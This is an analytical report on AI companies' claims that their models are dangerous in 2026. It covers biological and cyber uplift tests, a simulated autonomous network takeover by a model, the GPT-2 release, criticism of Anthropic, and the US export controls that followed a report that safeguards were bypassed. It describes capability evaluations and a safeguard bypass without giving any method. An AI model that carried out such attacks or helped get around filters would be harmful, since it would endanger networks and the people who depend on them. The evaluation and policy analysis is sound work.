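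Anthropic's tests also gave different results for written planning and laboratory work. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that a 2024 experiment with basic laboratory procedures found no evidence that Claude helped. In a later test, participants spent up to two days on a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons, and those with Claude 4 models scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. Models have clearly improved at writing such plans, though that is only part of the work. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology test questions no longer distinguish one model from another, and that recent gains are mostly on the difficult questions thought to matter for real risk.

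Specialists disagree about how much the difficulty of laboratory work still protects against misuse of biology. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak barrier because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells. But if beginners can already do so much with videos and search engines, AI adds less than it seems to. Laboratory robots could weaken the barrier further. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a robot following instructions written by a model assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts, although three successes at one routine procedure are weak evidence.

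### What developers claim about experts

Anthropic's tests now focus on experts. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's chemical and biological risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, this is because Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. When Anthropic explained that judgement for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it conceded that being fully confident in it was hard. It made a bolder claim about experts, saying the model could probably speed up well-funded teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

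The strongest evidence for this claim came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the six teams included a plant disease specialist. Two of the teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one, so Anthropic suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

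That is a striking saving of time if the graders were right, but every team had the model, so nobody measured what the same people could have done without it. There were also only six teams. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five by chance. The teams produced plans rather than a working defence, so the exercise, like the tests on novices, does not show what people could do in a laboratory.

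Anthropic did run a chemistry trial with a comparison group, in which seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. It reported that the model gave significant uplift but also had weaknesses that could ruin real work, such as faulty arithmetic and invented quantities stated as confidently as sourced ones. In the same month, Anthropic judged that another model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave only limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. Two models released by one company within weeks can differ a great deal, so "AI" is too broad a category to compare with weapons.

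These claims deserve attention because Anthropic has data that outsiders lack and has published evidence against its own conclusions. They are still a company's judgements of its own products, and no public laboratory trial has tested experts with and without AI. Some outside experts are less worried about today's chatbots. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers their net effect on the present risk relatively limited, according to a Greek report on enikos.gr about a *New York Times* analysis. According to that analysis, specialised models trained directly on genetic data pose more danger.

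### Cybersecurity: a simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

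AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, the improvement from three to six could be luck. But the later version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before, which makes real progress more likely.

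The simulated network was an easy target. It had no staff trying to stop the intruder and no defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the model access to the network, so it did not have to break in from outside. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the test may understate the model's ability, because its results were still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit.

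The AISI simulation is better evidence that a model resembles a weapon than any of the evidence from biology, because the model carried out the attack itself instead of advising someone else. It is weaker evidence on marginal risk. A skilled attacker could presumably take over the same network without AI, so the model would mainly save them time. It might let someone without those skills carry out an attack they could not manage alone, but AISI did not compare people with and without the model. Anterola and colleagues consider the simulation the best public proxy for the abilities the frameworks describe, but not a direct estimate of how often real crimes would succeed.

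### What carries over from pathogens and nuclear material

The comparisons with biosafety levels and nuclear material work best for theft. Someone who steals enriched uranium or a model's weights can skip some of the hardest work. Anthropic admits that a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It therefore makes sense to match security to the hazard, as biosafety levels do, and to vet people and record who has access.

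Nuclear controls rely on scarcity. A bomb needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large, conspicuous plants to produce, and inspectors can measure how much a country has. Training a leading model also takes a great deal of money and equipment, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Someone who steals a model can make many more copies, while the owner still has the original. Pathogens are a closer match, because people can also produce more of them from a small sample.

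Developers can also give the weights away. Bengio and colleagues found in November 2025 that freely downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and that researchers still had no mature way to prevent their misuse. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer can't recall it. Restricting one company's model may then only delay the spread of an ability, though a delay can be valuable if defenders use it. Holding back a model might not even cause a delay if AI can recreate it. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can reconstruct specialised biology tools from limited published information. If they can, this could undermine attempts to restrict access to those tools.

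A model's danger is also much harder to measure than the enrichment of a uranium sample. A model's abilities, unlike those of a microbe in a freezer, depend on the tools and computing power that people give it, and they can change between versions with the same name.

The nuclear comparison is particularly misleading in cybersecurity because defenders can use the same abilities as attackers. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner repair it, whereas owning a nuclear weapon does not make a city able to withstand one. AISI notes that defenders have already reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. Restricting such a model to a few organisations leaves everyone else waiting for their help, but releasing it to everyone lets attackers look for flaws that nobody has repaired yet. Unlike with a nerve agent, it makes sense to release such a model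 to a limited group of defenders before giving wider access.

Defence takes longer in biology than in software, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and produce than a software fix. But the AI abilities that could help someone build a biological weapon also help researchers develop medicines. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab is supposed to speed up research on treatments and vaccines and prevent AI from helping anyone build such a weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

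Most users of general-purpose models want help with harmless tasks, such as writing code or improving a cover letter. Nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, so nuclear power is a fairer comparison than nuclear weapons, but electricity customers never handle uranium. Chatbot customers all use the model itself, and the same coding ability that helps with accounting software can also be used to write code for a cyberattack. Very strict controls on the whole model would therefore mostly affect people who pose no danger.

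Developers can instead restrict particular abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company released the same underlying model in two forms in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards. The filters miss some dangerous requests and, as Anthropic admitted when it launched the previous Fable model, block some harmless ones. Still, this approach means regulators don't have to choose between banning a whole model and leaving it unrestricted.

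## What does a developer gain and lose by describing its models as dangerous?

Whether or not the danger is real, a developer that compares its model with a weapon may impress customers, frighten voters or give officials a reason to intervene. People argue about these effects mostly by citing a few famous cases, because nobody can observe how the same company would have fared without its warnings.

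### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing English. It withheld the full model, citing the risk of malicious uses such as fake news and spam, and released a version about a twelfth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

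The decision brought GPT-2 far more press coverage than a paper on text prediction normally gets. It also annoyed many researchers, who thought OpenAI was exaggerating and complained that they couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have. The restriction held back determined people for about six months. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full-size model and put the computing cost at about $50,000.

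Releasing GPT-2 in stages gave OpenAI and others time to study the smaller versions first, which was the stated aim. The absence of misuse is hard to interpret. GPT-2 probably wasn't good enough to be worth misusing on a large scale. If so, OpenAI was wrong about this model, though its general worry about machine-written text has proved much more justified.

Dario Amodei co-authored the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark ran OpenAI's policy work at the time. Both later co-founded Anthropic, so people who distrust Anthropic's warnings can cite GPT-2 as a precedent.

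### Why cost makes a warning believable

Anyone can call a product dangerous, but a costly signal is more credible because it is an action that a bluffer would find too hard to take. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 for job applicants. An employer can learn something about applicants' ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one.

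A restricted release can work the same way. Suppose that holding back a model costs a company $500 million in sales. If the model is dangerous, holding it back also saves the company an expected $400 million in lawsuits and lost business after an accident, so the net cost is $100 million. A company with a harmless model has no such saving and bears the full $500 million. If a reputation for power and candour is worth $300 million, only the company with the dangerous model will hold it back, so outsiders can trust the signal. If it is worth $600 million, both companies will hold back their models, and outsiders can't tell which one is dangerous.

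To interpret a company's sacrifice, one therefore has to know its size, what the company gets in return, and whether it could have sold the model at all. OpenAI had no commercial service in early 2019, so it lost some goodwill among researchers but hardly any revenue by withholding GPT-2.

### Mythos and the bomb shelter

Claude Mythos Preview is a better example of a costly signal than GPT-2. Anthropic had paying customers in April 2026 but chose not to sell them its best model. It first offered the public a model of that class in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 with extra filters. The UK AI Security Institute had also tested Mythos Preview and found that it could take over a simulated company network, so the evidence of its abilities didn't come only from Anthropic.

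OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticized how Anthropic promoted Mythos. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes his version of the sales pitch: "We have built a bomb. We were about to drop it on your head." In Altman's version, the company then offers to sell a bomb shelter for $100 million, but only to customers it picks. He thought fear was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few supposedly trustworthy people.

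A developer can gain from restricting a model it describes as dangerous if the reputation is worth more than the lost sales. Exclusive access can make a product more desirable, and a company that can't yet serve everyone loses less by turning customers away. Anthropic has published no estimate of the revenue it lost by restricting access, so outsiders can't tell how strong a signal the restriction was.

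However, Altman's remark is poor evidence about Anthropic's motives. He was selling a competing product, and he conceded in the same interview that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, a Romanian account of the interview, adds that he expected some very dangerous models to need a different kind of release, although OpenAI would lean towards wider access. In September OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group. The charge that warnings about danger are marketing would also apply to OpenAI, because Altman has often warned about existential risk and has signed a public statement about human extinction, as Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* notes.

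Another complaint was about the model's name, Mythos. On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), an essay on a technology blog, notes that a *mythos* in ancient Greek was a story people received rather than verified, and argues that Anthropic wanted the public to receive its claims the same way. A product name is weak evidence of a company's intent. But most people could neither use the model nor judge the tests, so they did have to trust someone else's claims about the model.

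Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter *Stratechery*, asked why Anthropic released the model if it was so dangerous. The tiered frameworks allow a developer to release a dangerous model once its safeguards are good enough. Under that rule, Anthropic's position is consistent if the filters work.

### Customers and recruits

Anthropic made a clearer sacrifice over military work. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the president then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), Anthropic has told investors that the refusal cost it revenue. This shows that the company will lose money to limit how customers use its models, but not that any particular claim about biology or hacking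 is accurate.

People often credit Anthropic's public stance with commercial benefits as well. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) says that standing up to the government probably won Anthropic some customers, and mentions speculation that it helps the company recruit and keep talented staff. Anthropic did take market share from OpenAI in 2026, but its very popular coding tool is a simpler explanation. If the stance did help, that may be because Anthropic stood up to the government rather than because it warned about dangerous models.

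The warnings could help or hurt recruitment. A company that talks about catastrophe will attract people who worry about it, and some of them will decide that the company isn't careful enough. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could lead to disaster.

### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype. A company claims that its product will transform the world. Critics accept the claim, but say the effects will be bad and demand protection from them. They think they are opposing the company, but they are vouching for its most flattering claim to a new audience. Vinsel made this argument about technology in general in a Medium post before ChatGPT existed, and later applied it to AI on a Vice podcast.

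Prospect uses the idea to explain AI companies' warnings about their own models. It considers these warnings both sincere and a form of publicity. The companies describe the frightening possibilities themselves, so critics no longer have to.

Press coverage can then make the warning sound stronger than it was. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that humanity would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models, which is a much milder position than calling for a pause. Mint's *Did Dario Amodei's own AI warnings hand US Govt the justification* quotes that sentence but describes it as a call for a temporary halt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, likewise wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had called for a pause.

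In a 2024 essay, summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also complains that researchers who talk about the harms of technology prefer to study the latest hyped inventions, including ones that are barely in use and have hurt nobody yet.

Critics can challenge a company without advertising its models. EFF, the digital rights group, opposed the US government's June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. It argued that finding software flaws was hardly new for a language model and that competitors were already catching up. It also said that Anthropic had contributed to public anxiety and that regulators "should be cutting through the hype, not feeding it". Vinsel seems to want this kind of criticism, because it disputes the models' claimed power before discussing what to do about it.

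But calling a claim criti-hype doesn't show whether it is exaggerated. If a model really can take over a network, a critic who says so is reporting a fact, even if the company benefits from the publicity. Someone who dismisses every alarming claim as criti-hype makes the opposite mistake of assuming a claim is false because it helps the person making it.

### Rules that suit large companies

A more serious accusation is that Anthropic uses fear to get laws that hurt its competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Large firms can benefit even from rules that apply equally to everyone. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $100 million.

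In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Amodei responded that month to "inaccurate claims" about the company's policy positions, and wrote that there were products Anthropic would not build even if they made money. Wilcox (2026) renewed the charge in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, just after Anthropic went public. He argues that the company casts suspicion on models anyone can download because it makes its money from closed, expensive ones. He also cites its campaign to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Amodei compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

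Amodei had already responded to part of this in July. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports him saying that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on downloadable models, and that such models are a public good if they lack dangerous abilities. But he wants to stop chip sales to Chinese AI companies and ban large-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers). Both measures would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors. He defends them as ways to keep authoritarian governments from building more powerful models than the United States has.

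This shows that Anthropic has a motive, but a sincere company might well support the same measures. Another weakness in Wilcox's critique is that companies that sell chips or give models away also have money at stake in this argument.

The rules Anthropic has supported would apply to Anthropic itself. It backed California's law on frontier AI, which places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and so exempts start-ups from them. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the government should have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. A few days later, the government used a different power, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's models first, so if Anthropic was seeking an advantage over competitors, the strategy failed badly.

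The charge is stronger for rules that would apply to downloadable models or to companies just above the size limit. The largest developers don't agree on what they want. In *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Altman saying that a gap remained between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation. If strict rules simply helped big companies, we would expect more agreement.

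### Crying wolf

People may stop listening to a company that warns too often, depending on how well its warnings distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose a listener thinks that 20% of new models are seriously dangerous. If the company warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones, a warning should raise the listener's estimate to 43%. If it instead warns about 80% of the harmless ones, the estimate should rise only to 22%, and the listener might as well ignore the warning.

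Precautionary ratings make this problem worse because they will inevitably produce some false alarms, and the public will hear each one as a warning. Developers can limit the damage by saying whether they have found a danger or failed to rule one out. It also helps that they don't warn equally about everything. In the same month, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help with weapons and made much stronger claims about Mythos 5.

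When Anthropic launched Mythos, the journalist Ingram compared the company to the boy who cried wolf. He revised the story after the export controls, in *The Anthropic AI danger chickens come home to roost*. In the new version, the townsfolk set up a Wolf Detection Department and turn its full force on the boy. Anthropic's immediate trouble in June was that powerful people acted on its warnings, even if many commentators still didn't believe those warnings.

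### Are the warnings frightening the public?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. Those who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more concerned about catastrophic risks. They did not become less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which counts against the common objection that talking about extinction distracts people from those harms.

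These experiments measured the effects of news headlines shortly after people read them. A company's warning about its own product could have a different effect, since it may seem unusually honest or unusually self-serving. Researchers could test this by showing people the same product announcement with and without the warning, then asking whether they trust the company, would buy the product and want the government to regulate it.

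Altman has suggested that talk of AI's dangers may contribute to violence. After an attack on his home in the spring of 2026, he said that "doomer" talk had not helped, and neither had the way some other laboratories spoke about OpenAI. This was his own guess, and it was also an accusation against competitors.

Most of the visible political opposition to AI in American elections concerns data centres and jobs rather than dangerous models. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* reports that people in both parties largely oppose new data centres and worry about their jobs. By August 2026 candidates had spent more than $35 million on advertisements against data centres, and nearly 8% of video advertisements mentioned them, up from 1% a year earlier. One Senate candidate complained about land, water and electricity prices. Warnings about weapons may add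 to general unease, but a company that never gave such warnings would still have faced much of this opposition.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In October 2026, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its first public share sale that its views on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, lists some of the forms this might take: investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect employees. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes an Axios report that Anthropic nevertheless had no plans to change its behaviour.

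The company also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged this concern among its own staff and warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

This does not prove sincerity, even though a company trying to sell shares has every reason to sound safe. Shareholders can sue over an important risk that a prospectus leaves out but can hardly complain about one it includes, so lawyers put in everything they can think of. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares the length of the risk sections in several technology companies' filings. Anthropic's is the longest, at 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600. The second longest, at 50,400, came from Quantinuum,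 a quantum computing company that is not accused of using fear to sell its products.

The prospectus rules out one cynical theory, that Anthropic tells the public its models are dangerous while privately assuring investors that they aren't. The warnings didn't scare investors off, since Wilcox puts the company's value when it went public at roughly $1.5 trillion. Nobody can tell from that figure whether or how the talk of danger affected the price.

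### Did Anthropic talk itself into government controls?

The export controls of June 2026 persuaded many commentators that Anthropic's warnings about its models had backfired. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" had finally paid off and that "one reaps what one sows". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, thought the controls were bad policy but that Anthropic had largely brought them on itself by overstating the risk of catastrophe and repeatedly calling for export controls. SE Gyges, a pseudonymous AI researcher, pointed to Anthropic's years of public statements describing such models as security risks that the government should regulate.

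The *Financial Times* tried to put a number on the difference between Anthropic and its main competitor. It counted words in official statements, social media posts and contributed articles by Anthropic and Amodei, and compared them with OpenAI's and Altman's. Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet, gives the results for 2026 up to June, citing Ars Technica's version of the article:

| | Anthropic and Amodei | OpenAI and Altman |
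|---|---|---|
| Words about risk, regulation or safety, per 1,000 | 5 | 0.6 |
| "Risk" | 336 times | 30 times |
| "Safeguard" | 121 times | 33 times |
| "Vulnerability" | 128 times | 10 times |

The gap is large enough to show that Anthropic talked more about these subjects, but part of it may have little to do with alarm. "Vulnerability" is the ordinary technical term for a flaw in software, and Anthropic had just launched a model whose main selling point was finding such flaws. "Safeguard" is more often reassuring than frightening. The Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", so every statement about that dispute could add to the count for "risk" unless the newspaper excluded the phrase. Routine product announcements also lower a company's rate per 1,000 words without reducing the number of warnings it gives.

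The count also stops in June. OpenAI published its own warnings about GPT-6 Astra in August and September, so the full-year figures would probably look different. And a word count can't establish whether Amodei meant what he said or whether it influenced anyone in the government.

The language seems to have mattered. Wang and Gewirtz note in *State control* that Amodei said companies using Mythos had called it a "superweapon". Mythos was released soon after the Pentagon dispute, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser whom Ingram quotes, wrote that many people in Washington saw the release as a private company developing a weapon as a move against the government. States don't usually let private companies decide who may have a weapon. The Pentagon's chief information officer also seemed to resent the publicity, writing that some things were more important than "clickbait, and pre-IPO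 valuation".

Officials gave a different reason. In June Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said that trusted partners had found ways around Anthropic's safeguards and that the company had played this down. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who also blamed the company's response to the flaw. On their account, Anthropic, which had warned about the technology in general for years, got into trouble for seeming too unconcerned about a specific problem.

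Others think the government would have intervened anyway. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that anyone who spends trillions on something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert agreed that Anthropic had partly brought the intervention on itself, but he thought its warnings had only made a change happen sooner than it would have without them.

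OpenAI's experience supports Lambert's view. The company had mentioned risk roughly an eighth as often as Anthropic, yet soon after the export controls the government reportedly asked it to limit who could use its next model. Strong cyber abilities seem to have been enough to attract official attention. OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order. Anthropic's warnings may explain that difference, but so may its fight with the Pentagon and its handling of the flaw in Fable 5.

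## What did the US federal government do with the danger claims in 2026?

In June 2026, the US government responded to dangerous AI models in two very different ways. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme that would let officials examine powerful models before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Anthropic's warnings may have influenced how officials reacted, but there is better evidence for a more immediate cause.

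### The order of 2 June

On the first day of his second term, Trump cut back federal oversight of AI by revoking President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. This ended a plan for the Commerce Department to collect the results of adversarial tests on powerful models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

Official interest revived after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and declined to release it generally. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it spent the ten weeks up to 30 June working with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, White House offices and national security agencies on the approach behind the new order, which would put the start of the work in late April. In May, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command launched a joint task force. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*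 (Lau and Frame, 2026) describes it as part of a wider push to treat AI as a national security matter.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House seemed ready to sign an almost identical order in late May but abruptly postponed it. The main dispute may have been over how long the government could have a model before other trusted partners received it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The final order set the period at 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

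The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
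3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

As in a company's tiered safety framework, a dangerous ability triggers extra steps under the federal scheme. But the scheme has only one threshold, which covers only cybersecurity. The tests are also classified, so outsiders may never learn where the NSA has set that threshold, whereas OpenAI's definition of its Critical level is public.

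The order also explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but also the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, before that deadline.

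### Eighteen days of export controls

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one underlying model with different safeguards, as were the 5.1 versions that followed in September. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Lawrence reports that several unnamed sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the planned date several times and heard no objection.

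That second account comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which reconstructs the next few days largely from unnamed sources. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials about a report that its researchers had found a way to bypass the models' safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. An official said the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. Anthropic's side remembers a call at 1 p.m. on 12 June in which the company was given 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unexplained national security threat.

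Anthropic received the order at 5:21 that afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere, including in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

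More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk, PYMNTS reported in *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Anthropic also sent senior staff to Washington. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei's hands-off role in the talks helped reduce friction.

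On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, and exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained off, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could vet a small group of organisations but not the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models might reach the wrong users. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter to stop the reported bypass. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new filter, which blocked harmless coding requests more often.

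Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to work with officials on protocols for these and future models and to tell them about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic didn't keep those commitments.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technical knowledge need an export licence. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country. The government normally makes such rules in public, with time for comment, but BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is-informed" letter. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced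 chips to China.

The letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

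The second provision is much narrower than the order that relied on it. A concern about Chinese or Russian military intelligence could justify refusing access to certain users, but the order also covered users such as a hospital in Denmark and a Canadian engineer living in Seattle. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide licence requirement on every foreign person.

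Treating remote use as an export was also new. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text crosses the border. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. The bill suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked this power.

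Legal scholar Rozenshtein still thought the government had a plausible case (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Export law applies most clearly to model weights, but controlling them would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them. It would affect Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The government could also argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. But most answers have nothing to do with attacks, so to justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

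Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawsuits and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). The company had built its product around Fable 5. Its complaint argued that the order went beyond the powers Congress had granted (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), which left the government's legal theory untested.

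### Did Anthropic talk itself into the controls?

Many commentators blamed Anthropic's years of warnings, but other explanations circulated too. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists several of them and thinks the deciding cause may never be known. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds a report about access from China. The evidence for them varies a great deal:

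| Possible cause | What is documented | What rests on unnamed sources or thin reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own warnings | Two days before the order, Amodei called Mythos the "emblematic example" of frontier models' threat to national security | An official's remark to Axios that other models did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set" |
| A report that safeguards could be bypassed | Anthropic confirms that the report existed and that the order followed it | The calls from Amazon and other companies, and the 90-minute deadline |
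| Access from China or elsewhere abroad | The letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | A single-source claim that a China-linked group had used Mythos, which Anthropic says officials never raised; a claim that sharing Mythos with a South Korean telecoms company angered the White House |
| The dispute with the Pentagon | The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, and public hostility from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Any direct link between that dispute and the Commerce Department's letter |

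The bypass report is the best-supported trigger for the order. Anthropic and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, both put it at the start of the episode, though they disagreed about almost everything else. The report also explains the timing. Anthropic had been warning about dangerous models for years, and about 200 firms had access to Mythos by early June, but the order came the day after Amazon reportedly contacted officials.

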